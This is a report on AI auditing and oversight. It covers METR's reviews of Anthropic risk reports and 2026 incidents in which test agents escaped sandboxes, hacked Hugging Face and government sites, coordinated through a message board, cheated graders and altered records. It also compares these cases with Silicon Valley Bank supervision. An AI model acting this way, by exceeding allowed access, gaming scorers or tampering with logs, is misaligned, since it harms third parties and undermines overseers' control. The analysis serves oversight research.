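Anthropic had relied partly on a survey in which its staff described how they used the model. METR thought the survey showed little about the level of risk, because the sample was small, the answers were too coarse and the framing was poor. METR had also found in its own research that respondents to such surveys tend to misjudge how much AI helps them. Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no".

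METR's more serious criticism was of Anthropic's argument, which covered only whether AI could take over research completely. Anthropic hadn't considered that AI might greatly speed up AI research well before it could do the work alone, and that this could also be dangerous.

METR would probably have disagreed with Anthropic's conclusion based on the original evidence alone. It agreed because of what it had learned since the model's release. Its own tests had shown no such ability, and nobody had publicly reported that Opus 4.6 had automated an important field of research. METR expected Anthropic to revise the section, and wrote an updated *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) to cover the changes. METR still held in the updated review that the evidence didn't adequately support the conclusion.

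An audit's result can therefore depend on what the law requires the auditor to judge. Anthropic would have passed an audit of whether its risk was low, but failed one of whether it had demonstrated that the risk was low. The second test is more useful for predicting whether the company's next report will be right, because a company that reaches the right answer with a weak method may well get the next one wrong, especially if the risk is growing.

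### How fast Anthropic's research was speeding up

Anthropic published its next risk report on 14 August. It is 186 pages long and includes evidence up to 15 July, according to *Anthropic's AI Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on the site yage.ai. Anthropic raised its rating of the risk from misaligned models in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low".

Anthropic also disclosed an eleven-month gap in one of its classifiers, the programs that screen for dangerous requests. ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) says that the company hadn't noticed the gap earlier and that it retroactively worsened its rating for known chemical and biological weapons. METR's earlier reviews covered sabotage and automated research, so METR had no particular reason to examine this classifier, and even a very good reviewer of those sections could easily have missed the gap.

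METR reviewed two sections of the August report and published the first review, on misalignment, on 20 October. According to Zvi's summary in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, METR questioned the method but affirmed that the risk was low. METR reached a similar verdict on automated research in May.

The second review, by METR, involved much more work. Anthropic has set a threshold at which AI speeds up its research enough to make two years of progress in one. Before then, it plans to make its models harder to steal and to monitor its own AI development more closely. In its August report, Anthropic said it didn't believe it had reached this point, as Rodriguez explains in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*. METR had begun its own assessment, at Anthropic's invitation, two days before that report came out. According to Infobae, METR worked at the company from 12 August to 29 October.

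METR received test scores for unreleased models, figures on training compute, internal analyses and staff surveys, and it held about 15 interviews. It concluded that by October Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The 1.9-fold acceleration given earlier comes from this review, but METR wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute wasn't the cause. It gave little weight to informal polls in which staff using the newest model felt about 12 times as productive, because people had put little effort into their answers and one person's gain doesn't carry over to the whole company.

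METR's findings don't prove that Anthropic was wrong in August, because the company's evidence ended in mid-July. In the meantime, Anthropic finished training several more capable models. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists three that the company hadn't released, whose training ended in July, in August to September, and in September to October. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, wrote that on her reading Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. This isn't certain, because METR attributes about 80 per cent of the acceleration to AI. If the total speed-up is twofold, AI alone would account for a speed-up of roughly 1.8 times.

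In May, METR said Anthropic's argument left out the possibility of a partial speed-up. In November, that was the main thing Anthropic measured. By then Anthropic had stopped relying on the weak survey, but it also had less evidence because its best tests had become too easy for the newest models.

METR submitted a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic had the right to redact any of it. METR could only describe its access, say that something was missing, and state whether a finding depended on it. Anthropic also refused a few requests for information it considered too sensitive. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. In a statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argued that the details are commercially sensitive and would show other developers how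 to go faster. That is a reasonable argument for withholding them from competitors, but not from a regulator or a second reviewer.

This was closer in substance to an audit than METR's earlier reviews were, because METR collected its own evidence on a specific claim and could compare the result with a threshold that Anthropic had written down in advance. But METR didn't audit whether Anthropic had taken the precautions that go with the threshold.

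### Tests of single models before release

Most other outside reviews evaluate one model shortly before its release. They are narrower than an audit, and the measures they depend on can stop working.

METR published an evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on 26 June 2026 but did not consider its time-horizon figures for the model robust. It had noted in autumn 2025 that frontier models could already do many of the tasks it used to measure time horizons.

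Cheating can also make a time horizon unreliable. METR has found that in some runs on long tasks that looked successful, the agent had hacked the test or cheated in another way. Suppose a model appears to succeed in 50 of 100 attempts at eight-hour tasks, but cheated in 15 of the 50. If the testers count those 15 as successes, the success rate is 50 per cent and the model has a time horizon of eight hours. If they count them as failures, the rate is 35 per cent, and if they leave them out, it is 35 out of 85, or 41 per cent. In both these cases, the horizon is shorter than eight hours. None of the three methods is obviously right, since a model that cheats might have been able to do the task honestly.

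An auditor who repeats the same test every year needs to know when models begin to cheat on it. Otherwise, the auditor could mistake a change in how often models cheat for a change in what they can do.

Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) reports that experts at the UK's AI Security Institute needed six hours to find a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 in April 2026. A universal jailbreak is a way of asking that gets past a model's safeguards on any forbidden topic. OpenAI said that it had fixed the problem, and that its own outside testers had confirmed that the final version blocked all the verified high-severity cyber jailbreaks. But the institute couldn't verify the final version, so its evidence covers only an earlier version of the safeguards than the one the public would rely on.

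In the article, Shakeel Hashim concludes that nobody outside OpenAI knew whether the model was safe to release. He concedes that the new safeguards may have been sound, and that OpenAI also monitors users and bans suspicious accounts. More broadly, he objects that developers don't have to listen to their evaluators. One more day of testing might have shown whether the original jailbreak still worked, but not whether experts could find another in six more hours.

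SecureBio evaluated the same model's knowledge of biology and found that it could help solve practical problems in virology laboratories at an above-expert level. This finding about capability does not show whether a malicious user could get such help from the public version, so an auditor would have to combine it with tests of the safeguards.

Evaluators may also need the developer's permission to learn from each other. Apollo Research had tested an early version of Opus 4, but METR could not discuss Apollo's findings until Anthropic allowed it. If each evaluator knows only its own results, all of them may miss a pattern that the developer could see.

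### How much time evaluators get

The published record contains more about how long reviewers worked than about how long they had before a launch. METR's review of the pilot sabotage report lasted almost ten weeks, and its work at Anthropic in 2026 lasted eleven, but Anthropic's release of a particular model did not depend on either. The six hours given for GPT-5.5 are the time experts needed for the attack, not the time the institute had with the model.

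An evaluation before release has to end by the launch date unless the developer is willing to postpone the launch. METR published its summary on Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September, the day Anthropic launched the model, so customers could read it immediately. They couldn't have done that with a review that took ten weeks. But the more the developer changes the model in the last few days before launch, the less such a summary applies to the version customers get.

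A company can make evaluators' work easier by giving them earlier versions of a model, telling them exactly what it changed afterwards, and letting them keep testing after the launch. These steps would have helped with GPT-5.5, where the most important question was about a late fix.

### How old the evidence was

The table gives the date of the latest evidence the companies supplied, or of the draft METR reviewed. METR sometimes added newer evidence of its own. The last column lists releases by the companies under review and is not exhaustive.

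| Review by METR | Evidence cut-off | Published | Lag in days | Models released in between |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot sabotage report | 26 October 2025 | 28 October 2025 | 2 | None |
| Sabotage report on Opus 4.6 | 3 March 2026 | 12 March 2026 | 9 | None |
| Frontier Risk Report | 16 March 2026 | 19 May 2026 | 64 | Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5; Claude Mythos Preview for selected partners |
| Automated research, February report | 24 February 2026 | 8 May 2026 | 73 | Claude Opus 4.7; Claude Mythos Preview for selected partners |
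| Misalignment, August report | 15 July 2026 | 20 October 2026 | 97 | Claude Opus 5.5 and others |
| Automated research, August report: Anthropic's evidence | 15 July 2026 | 5 November 2026 | 113 | Claude Opus 5.5, Haiku 5.5 and others |
| Automated research, August report: METR's evidence | 29 October 2026 | 5 November 2026 | 7 | None |

The two shortest lags at the top understate the delay because they are counted from the last draft that Anthropic sent. METR received the first draft of the pilot report on 20 August 2025, 69 days before publication. Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 while METR was still reviewing the company's claims about Opus 4 and 4.1.

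A capability that doubles every four months grows by about 44 per cent in 64 days and by about 90 per cent in 113 days. The lag of the Frontier Risk Report is therefore tolerable by itself, but the wait for the next report is longer. If METR repeated the exercise nine months later and again took about two months to publish, the capability would have grown almost sevenfold between the first evidence cut-off and the second report.

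The last two rows of the table concern the same review. Until METR published in November, readers who relied on Anthropic's August report had evidence from July. METR's own evidence was only a week old at publication because METR kept collecting it almost until then, although the whole review took much longer than reading a company's report. A slow review can still report recent evidence if the reviewers can stay and keep updating what they know.

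Some reviewers try to make a conclusion last longer by tying it to a level of capability. In the pilot report, Anthropic extended its claim to future models within a stated scope, and METR agreed. Such a conclusion can remain valid until the company trains a model that exceeds the limit, which could happen within days or not for years.

The February claim about automated research applied to Opus 4.6 and less capable models. By the time METR's review appeared in May, Anthropic had released Opus 4.7 and was offering Mythos Preview to selected partners. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, later wrote that the company first had Mythos-class models in February, the month of the risk report. So the models that most needed a review may have been outside its scope from the start.

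## Would an annual audit have caught the AI agent incidents of 2026?

A yearly audit planned in January 2026 could probably have found the open internet connection through which Anthropic's models broke into three organisations, but only if the auditors had tested environments built by an outside contractor. Such an audit would probably not have stopped OpenAI's agents from attacking Hugging Face in July. Some of the weaknesses behind that attack were old enough for an audit to find, but OpenAI was still training the model that led the attack when the first warnings appeared, and its repair of the server that the agents had misused held for less than two days.

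### What happened, and who noticed

OpenAI measures how well its models can exploit security flaws with a set of tasks called ExploitGym. The agents are supposed to work separately and without internet access, and OpenAI switches off some safeguards to see what the models are capable of. In July, agents found a way onto the internet through a server that supplied them with software packages. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on this server. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, which studies AI safety.

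Hugging Face cut off the intruders on 13 July and announced a security incident on 16 July. The next day, OpenAI asked Hugging Face, as a customer, whether any of OpenAI's data was affected. On 19 July, OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert about a later test run. Investigators then found stolen credentials that Hugging Face had already replaced, and on 20 July OpenAI concluded that its own agents were probably the intruders, according to OpenAI's August technical report.

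Anthropic responded to this news by reviewing 141,006 of its own past test runs in which a model could have reached the internet, according to its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). In six of them, a model had broken into the systems of one of three real organisations. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but the environments of its contractor, Irregular, were online because the two companies had misunderstood each other. The models used basic methods, such as exploiting weak passwords. One also published a malicious software package, which ran on 15 real systems.

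The Australian case took the longest to emerge. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026) reports that an unreleased OpenAI model accessed non-public statistics from Medicare, the national health insurance system, while searching for answers during an evaluation. The model also breached other government websites. OpenAI learned of this in August and told the government in September by emailing a publicly available address. OpenAI says the model accessed no personal health records. *OpenAI breached Australian government site in June, PM Albanese reveals* (Zimmermann, 2026) reported the prime minister's disclosure on 23 September.

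| Incident | Date | Who discovered it | Victims told | Made public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents attack Hugging Face | 11–13 July | Hugging Face, by 13 July; OpenAI recognised its agents' role on 20 July | 20 July | 16 July by Hugging Face; 21 July by OpenAI |
| Anthropic's models break into three organisations | From April | Anthropic, 24 July | 27 July, though Anthropic could reach only two | 30 July |
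| OpenAI's model accesses Medicare statistics | 18 June | OpenAI, August | 10 September | By 23 September |

None of the incidents was discovered through a scheduled review. Anthropic began its review because of the Hugging Face attack, and OpenAI found the Australian breaches while reviewing training incidents after the same attack. If Hugging Face and OpenAI had not noticed that attack in July, Anthropic and OpenAI might have taken much longer to discover the other intrusions.

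The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* reports that Anthropic's wider search brought its total to four incidents, all in tests built by the same contractor. Over the summer, the outlet had reported on three breaches at three AI labs that shared a vendor. Claude Mythos 5 also took unauthorised actions on the live internet during testing by the UK's AI Security Institute. The testers had given the model internet access on purpose, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

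### What auditors would have planned in January

Nobody carried out such an audit, so its plan can only be inferred. The auditors would probably have ranked help with biological weapons, cyberattacks by customers and theft of model weights highest, as in the invented plan described earlier. They would have given a low score to agents that exceed their permissions. In autumn 2025, Anthropic had rated the risk of sabotage by its models as very low, and METR had agreed. METR didn't publish its catalogue of agents overstepping their limits until May.

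An annual audit might not have covered evaluation environments, the closed computer systems in which developers test models. Auditors would have read the test results, which are the main evidence on cyberattacks, but they would have had little reason to inspect the environments themselves. Anthropic acknowledges that an environment containing only fictional targets may appear low-risk. Its tests also ran on infrastructure with no access to customer data or sensitive internal systems. Auditors who scored severity by what Anthropic itself could lose would have scored that infrastructure low, but the intrusions harmed other organisations.

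OpenAI seems to have set similar priorities. Before the attack, it monitored its models' reasoning mainly when staff used them for coding, and less in research runs. An audit that started from the company's own risk assessment would have had the same gap.

Contractors are even easier to leave out of an audit, because an auditor's agreement with a developer doesn't automatically give access to the developer's suppliers. The auditors might have read Irregular's contract and security policy, but they wouldn't have learned from either that a particular test machine was online.

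An annual audit would have partly covered network isolation. Auditors who worry about theft check whether outsiders can get in and whether model weights can get out, so they focus on the systems that store the weights. They would have been less likely to examine a server that supplies software packages to test agents. With only ten days for agents in a January plan, they would more likely have spent them on the agents that staff used every day.

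### Faults that a routine test could have found

An auditor could have found Anthropic's open connection by starting one of Irregular's environments and trying to load an ordinary website. The test would have taken minutes, and if the site had loaded, that would have contradicted what Anthropic was telling its models. The connection was open by April at the latest, so auditors doing fieldwork from March to May would have had a good chance of finding it. They could then have prevented any later intrusions.

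Anthropic's reviewers found all three incidents within a day of starting because they searched all 141,006 runs for signs of internet access. Reading a random sample would have worked much worse. Six of the runs contained break-ins, so a random sample of 299 had only a 1.3 per cent chance of including one. Auditors would have had to read about 55,000 runs to raise that chance to 95 per cent.

Auditing the contractor could have protected several developers at once. But any single developer's auditor would have had little reason to do it, and the contractor was one of the outsiders meant to make testing more independent. According to The Next Web, Anthropic now requires such partners to meet certain conditions before they run unreleased models without safeguards.

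A connection test would have missed the problem at the AI Security Institute because the model was meant to have internet access. An auditor would have had to ask what the model was allowed to do online and who was watching it.

OpenAI had weaknesses that an auditor could have criticised without predicting an attack. Its research agents shared one package server and often one login, so separate agents could leave files there for each other. An auditor could have checked this with two test accounts. The auditor could also have compared the list of research runs with the list of monitored runs to see how little of this work the monitoring covered.

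OpenAI believes its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. This is plausible because the agents described their plans very explicitly in their written reasoning. But OpenAI tuned that monitoring after it knew what to look for, and Wijk and colleagues had no mandate to assess safeguards.

### Behaviour that developed during the spring

The agents' conduct was harder to anticipate than the faults in the infrastructure. OpenAI's report contains these warnings:

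| Date | What happened | Response at the time |
|---|---|---|
| 20 April | An agent wrote a file to the package server, the first known case | None reported |
| 12 May | An agent left a note there asking other agents for a missing file | None reported |
| 26 May | Agents used the server to reach the internet | Around this time, an internal team saw messages between agents and forbidden internet access |
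| 26 June | Agents gained administrator rights on the server | None that day |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool flagged suspicious scanning of the network | Staff traced it to an ExploitGym run but decided not to stop the run |
| 4–6 July | The server failed under the agents' traffic | Staff took it offline, closed the known gaps and rebuilt it |
| 7–8 July | Tests resumed, and agents reached the internet again | None until 19 July |

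Suppose auditors could have recognised the danger from 12 May, when an agent left the first note, 60 days before the attack on Hugging Face began. If they had examined the server on one random day of the year and warned OpenAI immediately, the chance of a warning before the attack would have been 60 in 365, or about 16 per cent. If they had warned OpenAI only in their report, six weeks after the evidence cut-off, the cut-off would have had to fall between 12 and 30 May, and the chance would have been about 5 per cent. With the 31 May cut-off in the yearly cycle described earlier, the report would have arrived during the attack or shortly afterwards.

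Competent auditors who recognised that agents were escaping onto the internet would have phoned the company the same day, but in May there were few signs of it. By July, 1,200 of the tens of thousands of agents were using the message board, so a random sample of 299 transcripts would almost certainly have included at least one from those agents. OpenAI hasn't published a count for May. In a later review of one training run, it found that agents' unauthorised communication became much more serious as training went on, but not much more frequent.

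Testing OpenAI's products wouldn't have helped much either. In the company's experiments after the attack, the model's tendency to break into infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold when it ran with ChatGPT's instructions and software. Also, about 95 per cent of the agents in the attack ran on a research model that OpenAI never intended to release, according to Wijk and colleagues. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol.

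### Did the scope fail, or the calendar?

The argument against the scope is that many people had a chance to act. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several warnings that OpenAI missed or didn't act on. Staff who investigated the alert of 27 June, two weeks before the attack, already knew that agents were using the server to exchange messages and move through the network. OpenAI concedes that, in hindsight, some of these signals could have led to an earlier response.

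On this view, it would have been enough for an auditor to ask who could stop a test run, what evidence they needed, and whether the people who understood AI behaviour ever saw security alerts. The auditor would not have had to predict rogue agents. OpenAI says that in early July the leaders responsible for incident response didn't grasp the significance of the message board. An auditor could have exposed this weakness with a staged alert in March. OpenAI has since adopted a rule that staff should pause an activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false, and auditors could test this rule with a staged alert too.

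The opposing view is that no planned audit would have been in time. In January, the model that led the attack hadn't finished training and the agents' message board didn't exist. The agents also found several flaws in the package server's software that even its maker didn't know about. An expert might have found only one of them.

The repair in July is the best evidence for this view. OpenAI's staff removed the shared login from new research runs, blocked the known weaknesses and rebuilt the server after discovering that agents had taken it over. Agents were back on the internet within 47 hours. If an auditor had reported the problem in May and OpenAI had made the same repair, the attack might have come a little later or by a different route.

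A more drastic repair could have worked. After the attack, OpenAI first blocked all outgoing network traffic from these research runs and then removed the package server from their environment. An auditor probably could not have persuaded the company to do this in the spring, when no one outside the company had suffered damage and many research runs depended on the server.

Anthropic's intrusions were therefore mainly a failure of audit scope, since the fault was simple and lasting and a single test could have revealed it. A wider scope would also have improved OpenAI's chance of stopping the Hugging Face attack early, but with only annual audits that chance would probably still not have been good. The auditors would have had to find the design faults, get OpenAI to make stronger repairs than it chose on its own, and return after the agents changed their methods.

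It is less clear whether an annual audit would have caught the access to Medicare statistics. It happened on 18 June, after the illustrative cut-off, but OpenAI's representative called the Australian breaches "not super sophisticated", and auditors could have asked in the spring whether anyone checked what models did when they reached the internet. If the Hugging Face attack hadn't prompted OpenAI to look back, auditors sampling the year's logs in spring 2027 might have been the first to notice the access, about nine months later.

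### What the investigators concluded about causes

OpenAI blames an unusual combination of impossible tasks, models that kept working on them for a very long time, and messages that drew other agents away from their assignments. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, including 198 that no model has ever solved. Those 198 make up 22 per cent of the set but 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. OpenAI also found that training had sometimes rewarded cheating. In one case, an agent got into the place where the correct answer was stored, copied the answer and received a positive reward.

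Wijk and colleagues agree that impossible tasks drove agents to look for ways to cheat, but they think the agents attacked mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked, whereas OpenAI says the agents were trying to find or steal solutions. Within hours of setting up the message board, agents had worked out how to produce a passing answer for any task, but they assumed that the scorer would read their transcripts and disqualify them for cheating. OpenAI had no such check, so the agents could have cheated successfully without attacking anyone.

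If agents want answers, a developer can protect the answers better, but if they want to look honest to a scorer, they have a reason to interfere with the records that auditors rely on. Wijk and colleagues found altered records in about 7 per cent of the transcripts they examined. All the cases they noticed were small, obvious experiments, but the researchers couldn't rule out subtler ones. OpenAI says that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors see. The two accounts are hard to reconcile, and an auditor would be wise to ask for records stored where agents can't reach them.

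Anthropic considers its own incidents closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models' alignment, meaning how well their behaviour matches what their developers intend, but this is only partly convincing. The false information about internet access explains why the models began attacking real systems. But Claude Opus 4.7 recognised in all four of its runs that the target was real, and it didn't stop. Claude Mythos 5 reasoned that its plan would be unacceptable on the real internet, then convinced itself again that it was in a simulation. Only the newest of the three models stopped once it had evidence that its target was real, and Anthropic warns against drawing firm conclusions from so few cases.

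A connection test would have prevented all of this, but it would not have shown how the models would behave. To learn that, auditors would have had to place the models in situations where a real-looking target might be out of bounds, and read the models' reasoning.

### Who investigates afterwards?

The investigators from METR and Redwood had far better access than most outside reviewers. They spent six days at OpenAI, spoke with nine researchers and received about 1,300 transcripts with the models' full reasoning. The first set contained only about 285, but after they pointed out its limitations, OpenAI invited them back twice and gave them much more. They also used about $400,000 in free computing credits.

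However, OpenAI agreed to only seven questions, mostly about what the agents did and why. It also had the right to remove non-public information from the report. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) says the investigators were to examine only 7 to 13 July. Wijk and colleagues say the agreed period was 26 June to 13 July, but nearly all the transcripts they reviewed dated from 7 July or later.

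The agreed dates excluded April and May, when an early audit might have helped. The scope also excluded the causes in training, the safeguards, the company's response and its planned repairs. Almost all public information about the missed warnings therefore comes from OpenAI, which chose the dates and has an interest in the answer.

The investigators also had too much evidence to read themselves, so they left much of the reading to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. These agents made mistakes that went unnoticed for some time, and the investigators couldn't rule out that the agents had also been deceptive.

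In July, METR had called for broader investigations with two parts, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. Investigators would establish what happened, including whether agents deceived people or would have done worse in other circumstances. They would then trace the behaviour to its causes, such as particular training runs, and judge whether the developer's repairs address them. METR thinks this could take weeks or months, with a narrower investigation first to establish the basic facts. The work at OpenAI covered most of the first part and none of the second. Anthropic has also planned for METR to independently review its incidents.

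A reader who commented on the LessWrong version of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior* blamed OpenAI for the restrictive terms and asked for the kind of access that the US National Transportation Safety Board has when it investigates plane crashes and other transport accidents. If companies don't grant this access voluntarily, the reader suggested a law that would require it once an incident reaches a predetermined severity.

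A federal investigator with legal powers could choose its own dates and questions, interview staff who would rather not talk, and publish findings without the company's consent. The main argument against these powers is that companies may volunteer less if everything they share can end up in a public report. Wijk and colleagues, who had no such powers, still worried about discouraging developers from inviting outsiders in, and say this influenced some decisions about drafting and redactions. An investigator who relies on a company's invitation may therefore hold back too.

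Politicians have made their own inquiries. ABC News' *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on breach* (2026) reports that US senators demanded information from the company in September. Australia set up a task force, and at a parliamentary hearing in October OpenAI apologised and supported mandatory breach reporting. Legislators can establish when a company knew something and whom it told, but they are badly equipped to work out from thousands of transcripts why an agent acted as it did.

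### How far hindsight can be trusted

The warnings look clearer now than they did at the time. Someone who knows about the attack can read one note from 12 May as the beginning of a conspiracy, but an engineer reading it then would have seen an agent asking for a missing file. Security teams also deal with many alerts that lead nowhere, and OpenAI hasn't published how many other alerts its staff investigated that spring. Without that number, nobody can say whether stopping the run on 27 June would have been ordinary caution or whether the same standard would have stopped research every week.

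One of the investigators, writing in a personal capacity on the blog Planned Obsolescence, called the attack "an absolutely wild incident". Auditors in January could hardly have been expected to give a high risk score to the possibility that hundreds of agents would work together against another company.

The dates may also change. OpenAI describes the file of 20 April as the earliest confirmed case in 2026 on that server, and it is reviewing its agents' tests back to November 2025. If it finds that agents were already leaving each other notes or slipping onto the internet before January, the likelihood score of 1 in the imagined plan would have been wrong when the auditors wrote it down.

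## How have periodic inspections coped with fast-growing risks in other fields?

Inspectors can keep to their schedule and still fail to contain a fast-growing risk. Examiners made every required visit to Silicon Valley Bank, a Californian bank that tripled in size in two years, but it still collapsed in March 2023. They stepped up supervision too late, and although they knew of many weaknesses, they didn't make the bank fix them in time. Experiments in other fields suggest that extra or unannounced visits don't achieve much by themselves. When an Indian regulator doubled its factory inspections, compliance improved only slightly. Unannounced visits to Danish hospitals revealed no more faults than announced ones.

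### A bank that tripled in two years

Silicon Valley Bank mostly served young technology companies and the firms that invest in them. When investment boomed in 2020 and 2021, these customers deposited huge sums, and the bank put much of the money into long-term government bonds and mortgage-backed securities. These lose value when interest rates rise. The bank could hold them until they paid out in full, but only if its customers didn't withdraw their money first. At the end of 2022, about 94 per cent of deposits were uninsured, so customers had good reason to withdraw at the first sign of trouble.

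The bank's assets grew from $71 billion in 2019 to more than $211 billion in 2021, according to *Key Takeaways*, the Federal Reserve's summary of its review of its own supervision. That growth is equivalent to doubling about every 15 months, much slower than the four-month doubling assumed earlier for some AI capabilities.

The danger at Silicon Valley Bank grew much faster than the bank did. Interest rates rose from 0.25 per cent in March 2022 to 4.5 per cent in December. According to figures in the Federal Reserve Office of Inspector General's *Material Loss Review of Silicon Valley Bank* (2023), the bank's unrealised losses on its securities rose over that year from about $1.6 billion to $17.7 billion. An elevenfold rise in a year equals doubling every three and a half months, although we can't tell from two year-end figures whether the growth was exponential. Supervisors who scheduled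 inspections according to the growth in the bank's assets would have inspected it far too rarely. An auditor who judges an AI developer by its revenue or its number of customers could make the same mistake.

### What examiners found, and when

The Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco examined the bank, usually together with California's state regulator. Examiners rate a bank from 1 (strong) to 5 (critically deficient) overall and on six components, including management, liquidity (the ability to pay customers who withdraw money), and sensitivity to market risk. The table lists the most relevant examinations.

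| Began | Reported | Days between | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 29 November 2019 | 13 April 2020 | 136 | Overall 2, management 2, liquidity 1 |
| 30 November 2020 | 3 May 2021 | 154 | Overall 2, management 2, liquidity 1 |
| 16 August 2021 | 2 November 2021 | 78 | Liquidity management below expectations; six findings |
| 7 September 2021 | 17 August 2022 | 344 | Overall 3, management 3, liquidity 2 |
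| 14 March 2022 | 31 May 2022 | 78 | Serious weaknesses in the board, risk management and internal audit; three urgent findings |
| 22 August 2022 | 15 November 2022 | 85 | Model of interest-rate risk unreliable; new ratings to follow in early 2023 |
| 3 January 2023 | Never | – | Liquidity review, unfinished when the bank failed |

The Office of Inspector General confirmed that San Francisco examiners met the required examination frequency from January 2018 until the failure. It listed more than 40 examinations and rating exercises over those five years. A law that only required annual examinations would therefore have changed nothing.

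The reporting lag was a bigger problem than the interval between visits. Until 17 August 2022, the bank's current rating was from May 2021, based on work that examiners had begun in November 2020. The bank had almost doubled in size since then. When it failed, its overall rating was 3, which is defined as meaning that a bank gives some cause for concern but is unlikely to fail.

The only timing problem was that supervision lagged behind the bank's growth. Supervisors also didn't get known faults fixed, and customers finally withdrew their money faster than any inspector could have reacted.

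### The schedule lagged the growth

The Federal Reserve groups banks by size. Regional banks have assets of $10 billion to $100 billion, and banks above that range get more supervisory staff, stricter rules and closer monitoring. Until 2018, this closer supervision began at $50 billion, a size Silicon Valley Bank had already reached. Congress relaxed the law that year, and the Federal Reserve raised its threshold to $100 billion. It estimates that the change delayed closer supervision of the bank by at least three years.

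The bank first exceeded $100 billion in assets in December 2020, but the rules used its average over four consecutive quarters. That average passed $100 billion in the second quarter of 2021, when the bank had about $161 billion. An average over the past year always understates the current size of something that is growing quickly.

The move to the large-bank group was slow. The Federal Reserve dates it to February 2021. The inspector general dates it to June, partly because the regional team stayed on to finish its yearly ratings. The San Francisco Fed asked for 12 more examiners in March and had approval for all of them by June, but it didn't complete the new team until August 2022, 20 months after the bank passed the threshold. Nobody had written a procedure for such a move, since no bank had made it under the current rules.

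Supervisors knew the bank was approaching the threshold but were reluctant to act early. Senior officials worried that examiners would seem to be imposing large-bank rules on a smaller bank. Examiners' hours on the bank fell by more than 40 per cent between 2017 and 2020, partly because of the pandemic. One official later suggested that experts on large banks could join at $75 billion. The bank probably reached that size in the first half of 2020, about a year before the actual move.

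AI laws contain similar delays. Illinois applies its revenue threshold to the previous calendar year, so a company whose revenue rose from $100 million in 2028 to $2 billion in 2029 would first become subject to the audit requirement in 2030. This delay affects only newcomers, because today's leading developers are well above the threshold. When a developer grew large enough to need a licensed assessor under the FRONTIER Act, the assessor would need time to learn how the company works, as the new bank examiners did. The assessor might also hesitate to contradict another auditor's recent clean report.

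An earlier start probably would not have saved the bank. If the large-bank team had begun its liquidity examination in December 2020 instead of August 2021, its six findings might have arrived in early 2021, about eight months sooner. But all six were still open when the bank failed, even though it had had 16 months to deal with them.

### Known problems stayed open

Silicon Valley Bank had 31 open findings when it failed, about three times as many as comparable banks, according to the Federal Reserve's *Executive Summary*. Fifteen had been open for more than a year, and the oldest dated from June 2019. Twelve required the bank to act immediately.

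Supervisors had stronger measures available but kept postponing them. In autumn 2021, the large-bank team considered giving the bank's parent company a failing grade for governance. The team held back because the regional team had rated the company satisfactory only a few months earlier, and everyone involved decided to gather more evidence. The delay lasted until August 2022. Staff then spent more than seven months on a memorandum of understanding, an informal agreement in which the bank would have promised to fix its problems, but the bank failed before they delivered it.

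Staff told the Federal Reserve that they had felt pressure since about 2018 to reduce the burden on banks and to prove their case more thoroughly before acting, though no written policy required this. The review could not determine how much the pressure mattered, and it was the Federal Reserve's investigation of itself, conducted after a change in leadership. But the dates of the findings and ratings show repeated delays.

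Examiners gave the bank's interest-rate risk even less attention than its other faults. In their 2020, 2021 and 2022 examinations, they noticed deficiencies in how the bank managed this risk, but they issued no formal finding until November 2022, 115 days before the bank failed. In June 2022, a separate surveillance team at the Federal Reserve had named the bank among those with the largest unrealised losses. The examiners discussed an in-depth review but gave priority to governance and internal audit, where they had also found serious problems. They eventually scheduled the review for May 2023.

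Some critics blame the examiners' priorities more than their leniency. In testimony to the House Oversight Committee (2023), a witness described modern supervision as close to "examination-as-management consulting" and argued that examiners should concentrate on core financial risks. The inspector general found some support for this view, since the large-bank team looked mainly at committees, procedures and controls and paid too little attention to the losses. But the regional team had made the opposite mistake. It saw healthy profits and plenty of liquid assets, and kept rating management as satisfactory despite repeated weaknesses in risk management.

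Auditors of AI developers could make either mistake, by checking only compliance with the safety framework or by trusting good test results too much. Auditors under the Illinois Act can only report, so they also have less power than bank supervisors, who can restrict a bank's business.

The Federal Reserve's board in Washington, which graded the San Francisco Fed's supervision each year, didn't notice the problem either. From 2018 to 2022, every grade was "strong" or "effective", and in 2022 board staff praised the team responsible for Silicon Valley Bank for "superior ability". Checks on the work of licensed AI auditors can fail too.

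### A clean opinion 14 days before the failure

The accounting firm KPMG issued a clean opinion on Silicon Valley Bank's accounts on 24 February 2023, and the bank failed on 10 March. Senators Blumenthal and Johnson (2023) asked KPMG for its records, noting that it had also given clean opinions to Signature Bank and First Republic Bank shortly before they collapsed.

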